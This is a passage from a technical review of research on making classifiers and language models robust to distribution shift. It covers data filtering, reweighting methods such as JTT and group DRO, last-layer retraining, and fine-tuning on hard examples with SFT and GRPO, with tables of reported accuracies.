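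The tool-assisted test used the same kind of attack as the last stage of training, which could make the improvement look larger than it would be against a new kind of attack. But the classifiers from earlier stages, which had not trained on tool-assisted examples, were already harder to fool with the tool than the original classifier. Examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so the training had not introduced most of its remaining weaknesses.

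The failures that contractors found in the final classifier also tended to be less serious. In the worst of ten sampled failures of the original classifier, the text revealed that a character had lost a hand, while in the worst of ten for the final classifier, it only implied that a character's father had died earlier. However, when Ziegler and colleagues used the tool themselves, they found more direct descriptions of injury than the contractors had. The time a contractor takes to find a failure therefore depends on the contractor's skill as well as the classifier, and it doesn't measure how bad the worst remaining failure is. The study also didn't test the classifier on other kinds of text, such as news reports, where people may describe injuries differently.

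## Experiments that filter or reweight training data for classifiers

Filtering and reweighting cost much less than adversarial data collection because they use examples that already have labels. In most experiments, the gains seem to come from correcting an imbalance between groups in the training data. The gains are small or absent when the test data contain something that was not in the training data.

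### Training on what AFLite keeps

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 training pairs to 182,000, stopping the filtering earlier than they did for the 92,000-pair version described above. They trained RoBERTa on the full data, the filtered subset and a random subset of the same size, five times each. They then tested the models on three collections that other researchers built: HANS, a set of diagnostic questions, and a set of "stress tests".

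The HANS results include only pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. In some, the second sentence reorders the words of the first ("The judge thanked the actor", "The actor thanked the judge"). In others, it repeats a run of words from the first ("The judge near the actor slept", "The actor slept") or one of its clauses ("If the actor slept, the judge left", "The actor slept"). The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between training runs.

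| Test | Full data (550,000) | Random subset (182,000) | AFLite subset (182,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, reordered words | 88.4% ± 2.2 | 56.6% ± 14.7 | 94.1% ± 3.5 |
| HANS, run of words | 28.2% ± 3.4 | 19.6% ± 5.6 | 46.3% ± 6.0 |
| HANS, clause | 21.7% ± 7.1 | 13.8% ± 2.9 | 38.5% ± 15.2 |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% ± 1.6 | 56.4% ± 0.8 | 53.9% ± 1.6 |
| Stress tests, antonyms and numbers | 77.9% ± 2.5 | 68.4% ± 3.0 | 79.1% ± 1.0 |
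| Stress tests, spelling errors | 79.8% ± 0.8 | 78.6% ± 0.4 | 79.5% ± 0.4 |

The filtered subset was better than the random one on five of these six tests, by 25 to 38 points on HANS. On questions that need world knowledge, the random subset was better than both the filtered subset and the full data.

Training on the filtered subset gave accuracy 6 to 18 points higher on HANS than training on the full dataset, which is the more relevant comparison for someone who already has all the data. The other differences were small. Filtering raised accuracy by about a point on the diagnostic questions about logic and word meaning, but lowered it by 2.7 points on those about who did what to whom and by 1.5 points on stress tests with distracting words.

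The HANS gains may also overstate what the model learned. A model that simply answered "follows" less often would score higher on these pairs, and filtering did change the mix of labels. Even with the filtered data, RoBERTa was wrong on more than half of the pairs that repeat a run of words or a clause. Its accuracy on the clause pairs also varied widely between runs, and could easily have been 15 points higher or lower in a single run.

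In another test, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on either the full or the filtered SNLI, then fine-tuned it on the training data from each round of ANLI. Starting from the filtered data raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in round 1, from 48.3% to 49.1% in round 2 and from 50.1% to 52.8% in round 3. They did not include a random subset of SNLI for comparison, so training on less SNLI data might itself have helped.

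Filtering was less successful with images. Le Bras and colleagues cut ImageNet to 40% of its images and tested EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on ImageNet-A. Its accuracy was 20.6% with the full training data, 8.5% with a random 40% and 10.4% with the filtered 40%. Choosing the harder images recovered about 2 of the 12 points lost when the data was cut at random. They suggest that language models can manage with fewer examples because they have already trained on large amounts of text, while their image classifiers were trained from scratch.

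### Training on the ambiguous part of a dataset

Dataset cartography is another way to choose a subset. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that training RoBERTa on the most ambiguous third of a dataset gave better OOD accuracy than training on a random third, and sometimes better than training on the whole dataset. When the ambiguous subset was very small, the model could fail to learn at all until some easy examples were added back.

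Training on an ambiguous subset barely helped after Reif and Schwartz had removed the minority examples from their training data, probably because a subset can't contain examples that the dataset lacks.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* introduced a reweighting method, JTT, that needs no group labels for the training data. It works as follows.

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, T, so that it learns the common patterns but doesn't memorise the exceptions.
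2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on this set in the ordinary way.
5. Repeat with other values of T, λ and the usual training settings, and keep the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set that has group labels.

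On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the error set, so the set had about 257 images. With λ = 50, for example, waterbirds on land would make up about 14% of the images in each epoch, instead of 1.2%.

About half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. The first model probably misclassified them because the training data contains fewer waterbirds than landbirds. Removing these images from the error set lowered the second model's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

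The researchers also replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as with the original error set. So the images that the first model got wrong were about as useful as other images of the same kind of bird on the same background. The error set helped because it showed which groups needed more weight.

The table compares JTT with ordinary training, CVaR and group DRO. Only group DRO uses group labels in training. The task in CelebA is to predict whether a celebrity is blond, and in CivilComments whether an online comment is toxic. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

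| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% / 72.6% | 95.6% / 47.2% | 92.6% / 57.4% |
| CVaR | 96.0% / 75.9% | 82.5% / 64.4% | 92.5% / 60.5% |
| JTT | 93.3% / 86.7% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 91.1% / 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

On these datasets, JTT achieved 75% to 95% of group DRO's improvement in worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy fell most on CelebA, by 7.6 points.

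CVaR and JTT both give more weight to high-loss examples, but CVaR reselects them at every step. On Waterbirds, CVaR sometimes emphasised only 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT always emphasised nearly 90%. Updating JTT's error set every 10 epochs reduced its worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, while updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%.

In the ImageNet study of label shift described earlier, by contrast, fixed weights worked worse than changing ones. One possible reason is that Waterbirds has a single dominant shortcut, so the same groups need extra weight throughout training. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and the ones that need extra weight may change as the model improves.

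### Group balancing and last-layer retraining

Developers who have group labels can give rare groups more influence by balancing the groups. If a training set has 900 images of landbirds on land and 100 of landbirds on water, subsetting keeps 100 of each, upsampling draws each water image nine times as often as each land image, and upweighting multiplies the loss on each water image by nine.

Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average, and neither discards any data. But Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that both could make worst-group accuracy collapse during training on CelebA and CivilComments. This fits the theory that removing examples can change a model in cases where reweighting them can't.

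Last-layer retraining applies balancing only to the network's last layer. Developers first train the whole network in the ordinary way, then freeze all the other layers, reset the last one, and retrain it on held-out data. In the best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), the held-out data contain equally many examples from each group. The idea is that an ordinary network has already learned to detect both the bird and the background, but its last layer relies too much on the background.

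Earlier work found that retraining the last layer could help even if the held-out data were a random part of the unbalanced training data. To test whether retraining itself helps, Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the main training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. They compared each result with that of an ordinary network trained on both parts. Retraining helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the main training data, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining closely tracked that of an ordinary network trained with the same balance (correlations above 0.9), but the correlation was weaker on CelebA.

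Hill and colleagues used this to explain automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which retrains the last layer with extra weight on hard examples. Within a class, each held-out example gets a weight proportional to

exp(−γ · p̂),

where p̂ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p̂ = 0.9. With γ = 0, only the classes are balanced. The hard examples come disproportionately from the rare groups, so AFR approximately balances the groups without their labels. This is the same explanation that the replacement experiment suggests for JTT.

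### A comparison of 20 methods

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained with the best one three times. In their main comparison, no method had group labels in either the training or the validation data. Methods that normally balance groups balanced classes instead. Group DRO, for example, minimised the loss on the worst class.

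| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| CVaR | 75.5% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 57.8% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO, using classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| Balanced sampling of classes | 70.0% | 74.1% | 61.0% | 64.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |

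All figures are worst-group accuracies. Sampling equally from each class did about as well as group DRO, and both did better than JTT and CVaR, which are designed to find hard examples. Last-layer retraining had the highest average. Its lead on Waterbirds is probably due largely to the dataset, because researchers usually retrain the layer on validation data, and the Waterbirds validation images are much better balanced than the training images.

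The gains also depended on the kind of shift. Yang and colleagues balanced only the training of the last layer and averaged the change in worst-group accuracy over datasets of each type. The average change was +8.1 where the main problem was a shortcut, +11.9 where it was rare classes, and zero where it was attributes, such as a demographic group, that were rare across all classes. Where the test data contained attributes absent from training, the change was −0.4, and no kind of balancing they tried improved on ordinary training, as the theory would suggest.

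Higher worst-group accuracy can also have a drawback that average accuracy doesn't reveal. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. But Yang and colleagues found that, across models, higher worst-group accuracy was associated with lower worst-case precision. Worst-case precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, measured for the class where that share is lowest. A hospital could therefore find more sick patients in a neglected group but also raise more false alarms.

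Reported results for the same method can differ greatly between studies. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) applied group DRO to only the last layer of a network whose first stage of training was deliberately simple. Worst-group accuracy was 65.4% on Waterbirds and 75.7% on CelebA, compared with the published 91.4% and 88.9% for training the whole network. Part of the gap comes from using a different evaluation set. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists the same published figures for group DRO but probably copied them from earlier work, so a figure that appears in several papers may not have been reproduced.

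### How much depends on group labels in the validation data

JTT trains without group labels but uses them to choose T, λ and other settings. *Just Train Twice* also reports results for settings chosen by average validation accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
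| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When JTT's settings are chosen without group labels, its worst-group accuracy is below the 72.6% and 47.2% that ordinary training achieved with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. JTT's whole advantage on these two datasets therefore depended on the validation group labels. Settings chosen by average accuracy tended to allow more epochs and weaker regularisation, which let the network memorise the hard examples.

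A small number of group labels can be enough. With only 119 labelled validation images, JTT still had a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds, though this accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class is a good substitute that requires no group labels. When they used this rule to decide when to stop training, worst-group accuracy on six datasets was on average 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points below when they used average accuracy. The substitute works well when the weak group belongs to a weak class, as with blond men on CelebA, where blond people of either sex are uncommon. It can't detect a weak group within a class that has high overall accuracy.

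Even with this rule, JTT did worse in their comparison than in its original paper, by 15 to 33 points on the three datasets above. The lack of group labels may not be the only reason, because it lowered scores by less than 2 points on average across all methods. JTT is also sensitive to its settings, and 16 random combinations may have missed the best ones. On Waterbirds, for example, it did well with T between 40 and 60 epochs but worse outside that range.

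Newer methods still rely on group labels. *ProME* (2026) infers groups in the training data but uses real group labels to choose between models. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses labels for 15% of the CelebA validation data and 3% of the CivilComments validation data, and reports that they improve its results. When there are many small groups, accuracy on the worst one can be a noisy criterion for choosing a model. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that choosing by average accuracy on the three worst groups usually gave better results in such cases.

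### Putting the hard examples in the validation data

In *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024), Jain, Suggala and Shenoy used hard validation data to decide how much weight each training example should get.

The simpler version of the method first trains an ordinary classifier and calculates each example's margin, the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. It moves the examples with the lowest margins into the validation set. It then trains a new classifier on the remaining examples, while a second network adjusts the weights of those examples to reduce the classifier's loss on the validation set. The classifier never trains directly on the hard examples, but the second network gives more weight to the training examples that help with them.

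Jain and colleagues ran the same procedure with easy, random and hard validation sets to test whether the difficulty of the validation data matters. A large ImageNet classifier reached 83.2% accuracy with the easy set, 83.9% with the random one and 85.1% with the hard one, compared with 84.1% from ordinary training. Learned weights therefore slightly reduced accuracy unless the validation examples were hard. The ranking was largely the same on three tests with a real distribution shift: tumour slides from another hospital, wildlife images from new cameras, and eye scans from another country.

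Jain and colleagues also used existing hard images, from ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-A. They used part of each set either for validation or as extra training data, compared the two approaches, and tested on the rest.

| Use of the hard images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 75.65% | 46.1% | 77.31% | 6.2% |
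| Added to the training data | 74.89% | 47.4% | 77.08% | 6.6% |
| Used as validation data | 76.14% | 49.1% | 78.12% | 7.9% |

The first two columns are for ResNet-50 and the last two for the larger ResNet-152. Adding the hard images to the training data helped a little on similar images but hurt on ordinary ones. Using them for validation helped on both. However, the gains were small, and ImageNet-A accuracy remained below 8%. The hard test images came from the same collection as the validation images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other kinds of hard images.

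Label noise is a weakness of this approach too. With unlimited data, the full method looks for the slice with the highest loss even after a classifier is trained to do well on it, and mislabelled and ambiguous examples fit that description. Jain and colleagues report gains on two datasets with realistic labelling errors, but acknowledge that choosing examples by their margin works poorly when a very high share of labels is wrong.

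### Combining hard examples with hard features

Training on hard examples doesn't necessarily stop a network from relying on whichever feature is easiest to use. *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a method called W2D. In each training batch, W2D keeps only the 10% to 50% of examples with the highest losses. It then sets to zero the internal features that the network relies on most for those examples, so the network has to use others. For the last part of training, it uses whole batches again, because some easy examples might otherwise never appear.

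Huang and colleagues tested each part separately. In PACS and OfficeHome, models train on some styles of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and are tested on another. Terra Incognita consists of the camera-trap images from Beery and colleagues, and its test images come from new locations. For CelebA, the study reports a different measure from the worst-group accuracies above.

| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | CelebA |
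|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.5% | 63.3% | 42.6% | 86.3% |
| Hard examples only | 82.2% | 63.3% | 42.9% | 85.8% |
| Hard features only | 82.8% | 62.9% | 43.6% | 86.2% |
| Both (W2D) | 83.4% | 63.5% | 44.5% | 86.5% |

Selecting hard examples changed accuracy by less than a point on every dataset. Combining them with hard features gained 1.9 points on PACS and Terra Incognita, but almost nothing on the other two datasets. These experiments had no control that kept a random part of each batch. Group DRO did considerably worse than ordinary training on Terra Incognita, at 36.8%, so training for the worst mixture of known groups can lower accuracy when the test data come from new groups.

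The gain was much larger on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label but the relation can reverse in the test data. Huang and colleagues briefly trained a classifier that relied on colour, then used its errors to select the hard examples for a second classifier, much as JTT does. Average accuracy over three test conditions rose from 51.5% with ordinary training to 70.8%. Standard W2D, which selects examples by the current model's losses, reached 51.9%. Huang and colleagues explain that the examples that the colour classifier gets wrong resemble the test data with reversed colours. Hard examples from an old camera do not resemble images from a new one in this way.

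### A case where an unbalanced training set helped

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a task where having many examples consistent with a shortcut helped, whereas all these methods assume that too many are a problem. They trained small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, to decide whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number is odd or even. For 3, 8, 14, 5 and 6, the sum is 36 and the largest number is 14, so the shortcut gives the right answer. Changing the 6 to a 7 makes the sum 37, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

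The shortcut was right for 50%, 70% or 90% of the 16,384 training examples and always wrong in the test data. At 50%, it was no better than guessing on the training data, which is what balancing would achieve. Chou and Hoang trained 30 networks of each kind and counted how many reached 100% test accuracy at some point during training.

| Network | Shortcut right for 50% | Right for 70% | Right for 90% |
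|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Balanced data were best for the smallest network and worst for the two-layer ones. The proposed explanation is that when the shortcut is right for 90% of the examples, a network learns it quickly. The loss on those examples then falls almost to zero, and so does their gradient, which determines how much they change the network's parameters. The exceptions still have large losses, so they come to dominate training and push the network towards the true rule. A second layer may let the network learn this rule while it is still using the shortcut.

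Measurements during training partly support this. In the largest networks, attention at first favoured the largest number, then spread out in the networks that learned the rule. At 90%, the gradient from the exceptions ended up about 17 times as large as that from the other examples, while at 50% the two were about equal.

The average gradient can be much larger for exceptions than for ordinary examples even when a network isn't learning the rule. When a network has stopped improving, the total gradients from the two groups must cancel, so if there are nine times as many ordinary examples as exceptions, the average gradient of an exception must be about nine times as large. The one-layer networks that remained stuck on the shortcut had ratios of about 9 and 11 between the two averages.

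The shortcut may also have helped for a simpler reason, which is that both it and the true rule require a network to learn which numbers are odd. On balanced data, the network has to learn this and the rest of the true rule at once. Chou and Hoang's measurements are compatible with this explanation, because the two-layer networks already distinguished odd from even numbers well while relying on the shortcut. If it is correct, a shortcut that has nothing in common with the true rule, such as the background behind a bird, might not help.

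Imbalance helped in all four main versions of the task, but the size of the benefit varied a lot. When the task was to find the remainder after dividing the sum by three, up to 93% of the two-layer networks succeeded with one shortcut and at most 27% with another. With the second shortcut, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer network. In an easier version with smaller numbers, the largest networks always learned the rule from balanced data, so they did not need a shortcut.

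Some of the successes were also temporary. When the shortcut was right for 90% of the examples and regularisation was stronger, 21 of the 30 largest networks reached 100% at some point, but 15 of them later went back to the shortcut. A developer without test data like these would not know when to stop training.

Chou and Hoang did not run group DRO, reweighting or subsetting, so their study doesn't show that training on an unbalanced set works better than these methods. Even their most unbalanced training set contained about 1,600 exceptions to the shortcut. The proposed mechanism depends on these exceptions, because if the shortcut had been right for every training example, nothing in the data would have favoured the true rule.

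## Experiments that fine-tune language models on hard examples

Fine-tuning adapts a language model to a task by training it further on a smaller dataset. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether that dataset should contain hard examples. Fine-tuning a vision-language model on images that it always misclassified lowered its accuracy on drawings and other renditions by 14 points. But language models improved more when fine-tuned on the hardest tenth of a set of mathematics questions than when fine-tuned on the easiest tenth or a random tenth. The two experiments used different training methods.

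### Given answers and sampled answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns from a question x and a given answer y. The loss is

−Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token y_t (a word or part of a word) after the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. Every example counts, and answers that the model finds unlikely have the largest losses.

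In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and in these experiments a program checks whether they are correct. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of G answers to each question, gives answer k a reward r_k of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and calculates the answer's advantage,

A_k = (r_k − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the G rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. With eight samples, the advantages are as follows.

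| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to penalise |

If the model solves a question in none or all of the eight samples, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In practice, programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. GRPO therefore selects questions of medium difficulty without anyone filtering the data. It also gives a lot of weight to a rare success, even if it was a lucky guess.

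This selection changes as the model improves. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) used GRPO to train a four-billion-parameter model on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty. A group whose answers all receive the same reward provides no training signal, and such groups made up 26% to 29% of the total in the first 25 steps and 61% to 70% in the last 25.

### Supervised fine-tuning on images that a model always gets wrong

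Earlier work had found that models trained with RL often do better on out-of-distribution data than models trained with SFT. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, proposed that this is because GRPO implicitly filters out the hard examples that SFT has to train on.

To test this, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to name the object in a photograph, using 100 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. After a short first round of training on 400 images, the model answered each remaining image eight times. They called an image easy if all eight answers were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They then cut the three sets to the same size and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The table shows accuracy for the seven-billion-parameter (7B) version.

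| Further training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.26% | 57.32% | 41.13% |
| Easy images | 79.22% | 59.37% | 42.16% |
| Medium images | 85.52% | 58.67% | 42.49% |
| Hard images | 85.34% | 43.25% | 34.93% |

Training on hard photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet by 7.1 points, about as much as training on medium ones did. But it lowered accuracy by 14.1 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and by 6.2 points on ImageNet-A, even though ImageNet-A also consists of photographs that classifiers get wrong.

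The damage was much smaller on a second task, in which the model had to draw a box around the object described by a phrase. Training on hard examples changed the 7B model's accuracy on two OOD tests by +0.4 and −1.0 points. A 3B version lost 1.3 and 3.5 points.

Ordinary training data contain far fewer hard examples than these all-hard sets; in the full image dataset, 13.5% of the examples were hard. Removing them before SFT raised the 7B model's accuracy from 49.6% to 55.9% on ImageNet-R and from 39.1% to 44.6% on ImageNet-A, but lowered it by 2.3 points on ImageNet. Training with only 5% hard examples still gave accuracy 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-R and 2.5 points lower on ImageNet-A than training with none, about half the drop seen with the full 13.5%.

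Before training, the model's accuracy averaged 59.1% over the four OOD tests for both tasks. SFT on all the data lowered that average by 1.5 points to 57.6%, while GRPO raised it to 59.5%, SFT on medium examples to 60.4%, and SFT on easy and medium examples to 61.1%, a gain of 2.0 points. (Lu and colleagues print 62.1% for the last figure, but their four scores average 61.1%.) On ImageNet-R, all four kinds of training left the 7B model below its starting accuracy of 57.3%.

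It is not clear why hard images do so much harm. Lu and colleagues found that hard images produced larger gradients than the others throughout training, and so changed the model more. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to noisy or ambiguous patterns. Some of the hard images are probably mislabelled, since the highest-loss images in ImageNet often are, but wrong labels should also have lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself, where hard images helped as much as medium ones.

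SFT on medium examples matched GRPO, as one would expect if GRPO's advantage came from its implicit selection of examples. However, GRPO also penalized moving away from the starting model, which may have protected its OOD accuracy regardless of which examples it learned from.

### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

Lu and colleagues compared three levels of difficulty, measured with the model they were training. Kordi and colleagues used the ten bins described earlier, which are based on the answers of thousands of models. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each bin separately for five epochs. They then tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine bins of the same dataset and compared it with the original model.

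Training helped most on bins of questions close in difficulty to the training questions. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and eventually the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, a 14B model trained on the easiest questions improved on other easy questions, but the benefit fell quickly starting at about the middle of the difficulty range. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse on easy ones.

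The strength of the pattern varied by dataset and model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on one bin had little effect on performance on the others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training carried over moderately well between bins for Qwen models, but not between most bins for Llama models.

Many of the bins were also very small. Each held a tenth of a dataset, which is about 132 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions and about 76 questions in the smallest dataset. The experiment shows that neither easy nor hard questions alone are enough for good performance at every level. It doesn't show whether hard questions are better or worse than a random sample of the same size, which is the alternative most developers have. Kordi and colleagues didn't test mixtures of bins.

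*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared training on very easy mathematics questions, very hard ones and a mixture. It used on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Training on either extreme generally gave worse results than training on the mixture. But the questions came from three different datasets, so they differed in more than difficulty.

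### Reinforcement learning on the hardest questions

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a dataset a developer should use for GRPO if they can afford only that much. To estimate how often each model solved each question, they gave it five tries per question on GSM8K and ten on a task that involves tracking seven shuffled objects. They then trained on the easiest tenth, a tenth of medium difficulty, the hardest tenth or a random tenth, with the same number of training steps and samples. The table shows the improvement in test accuracy, in percentage points.

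| Task | Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Shuffled objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

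Fine-tuning on the hardest tenth of the training data gave the best result in every row. On GSM8K, it beat the easiest tenth by 22 to 31 points but the random tenth by only 1 to 5. Its lead over the random tenth was larger on shuffled objects, at 4 to 15 points, but a tenth of that task's training data was only 12 questions.

Pikus and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that GRPO learns from a question only when the model's answers to it are a mixture of right and wrong. On GSM8K, the hardest questions produced such a mixture in 30% to 40% of training steps, while the easiest did so in only 4% to 8%, because the models soon solved them every time. Across all the models and subsets, this share accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement (R² = 0.66). It doesn't fully explain the result, because the random tenth beat the middle tenth on GSM8K for all three models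 despite producing mixed answers slightly less often.

Selection also mattered much less for Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model that still had a lot to learn from easy questions. It gained 40.3 points on GSM8K from training on the hardest tenth of examples, 39.4 from a random tenth and 36.5 from the easiest tenth.

A second study of GRPO, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), reached a different conclusion. It trained two Qwen mathematics models on easy, medium or hard questions, and defined hard as unsolved in eight tries. Medium questions brought the largest gains and hard ones the smallest. Training on the easy and medium questions together worked better than training on the full dataset. Among questions that a model had solved at least once, however, including harder ones almost always helped.

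To find out why hard questions did so little, the researchers trained a model on one question at a time, using ten from each difficulty level. Easy and medium questions usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other problems. Some hard questions also improved it, but many made it much worse, in some cases worse than before training. One of the harmful questions was a geometry problem to which the model wrote "40" with no reasoning. The answer happened to be correct, so it received the full reward. GRPO gives a single correct answer among eight an advantage of 2.65, so it strongly reinforced guessing.

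### A translation model that learned to follow a glossary

SFT on hard examples worked well in a translation experiment. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, trained a 7B translation model to use the terms a glossary prescribes. For example, a company might want its Spanish documentation to keep the English term "pull request", which the model would normally translate as "solicitud de extracción".

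Liao and Melero had an earlier release of the model translate each training text without a glossary. They called a text easy if the translation already contained all the prescribed terms and hard if it missed at least one. They trained six models on the same 682,431 background examples plus 76,000 glossary examples, varying only the share of hard texts among the glossary examples. They then measured how often each model used the prescribed term when translating from English into German, Spanish or Russian. None of these three directions appeared in the glossary examples.

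| Share of hard glossary examples | German | Spanish | Russian | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1% | 80.1% | 70.5% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 90.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 91.0% | 88.1% | 79.6% | 86.3% |
| Random sample (about 52%) | 93.0% | 88.3% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 75% | 93.0% | 89.9% | 84.3% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 90.9% | 86.2% | 89.9% |

Term accuracy rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones, and general translation quality did not decline. The gain was largest for Russian, which did not appear in the glossary examples.

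But developers wouldn't normally train on data with every hard example removed. A random sample of the same size reached 88.5%, so the filter added only 1.3 points. Liao and Melero found this difference statistically significant by resampling the test sentences, which doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the random sample did 2.2 points better than the 50% mixture even though the two had almost the same share of hard examples.

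On GSM8K, hard examples similarly had a large advantage over easy examples and a small one over random examples. Reif and Schwartz also saw diminishing returns as they put more minority examples back into their training data. In all three cases, most of the benefit seems to come from having some hard examples rather than none.

Liao and Melero's filter was still useful, because it discarded nearly half of the data without a loss in accuracy. The public model they trained partly on filtered data used the prescribed terms 94.2% of the time in the 2026 competition. Only two of the 22 entries beat it on both term use and translation quality. Liao and Melero also trained the model on other new data, so its ranking doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

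### How much the training method explains

SFT trains the model on every example, while GRPO skips those that the model never solves. This could explain why hard examples hurt in Lu and colleagues' experiment and helped in Pikus and colleagues'. But the translation model was also trained with SFT and benefited from hard examples, and the two GRPO studies have conflicting results.

Chaudhry tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from its choice of examples, and registered his predictions in advance. He compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model and uses the correct ones for SFT. If the choice of questions explained the advantage, rejection-sampling fine-tuning should catch up once it trained on the questions that GRPO learns from. Chaudhry therefore kept the 73 of his 100 counting problems that the model had solved between one and seven times in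 eight tries.

Selecting problems didn't help. The model scored 67.3% before training. After rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it scored 69.6% with all 100 problems and 66.9% with the selected 73. After GRPO, it scored 78.8% and 77.8%, respectively. The 2.7-point drop with rejection sampling isn't good evidence that selection hurts, because it is only slightly larger than the differences of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry saw when he evaluated the same model on different machines.

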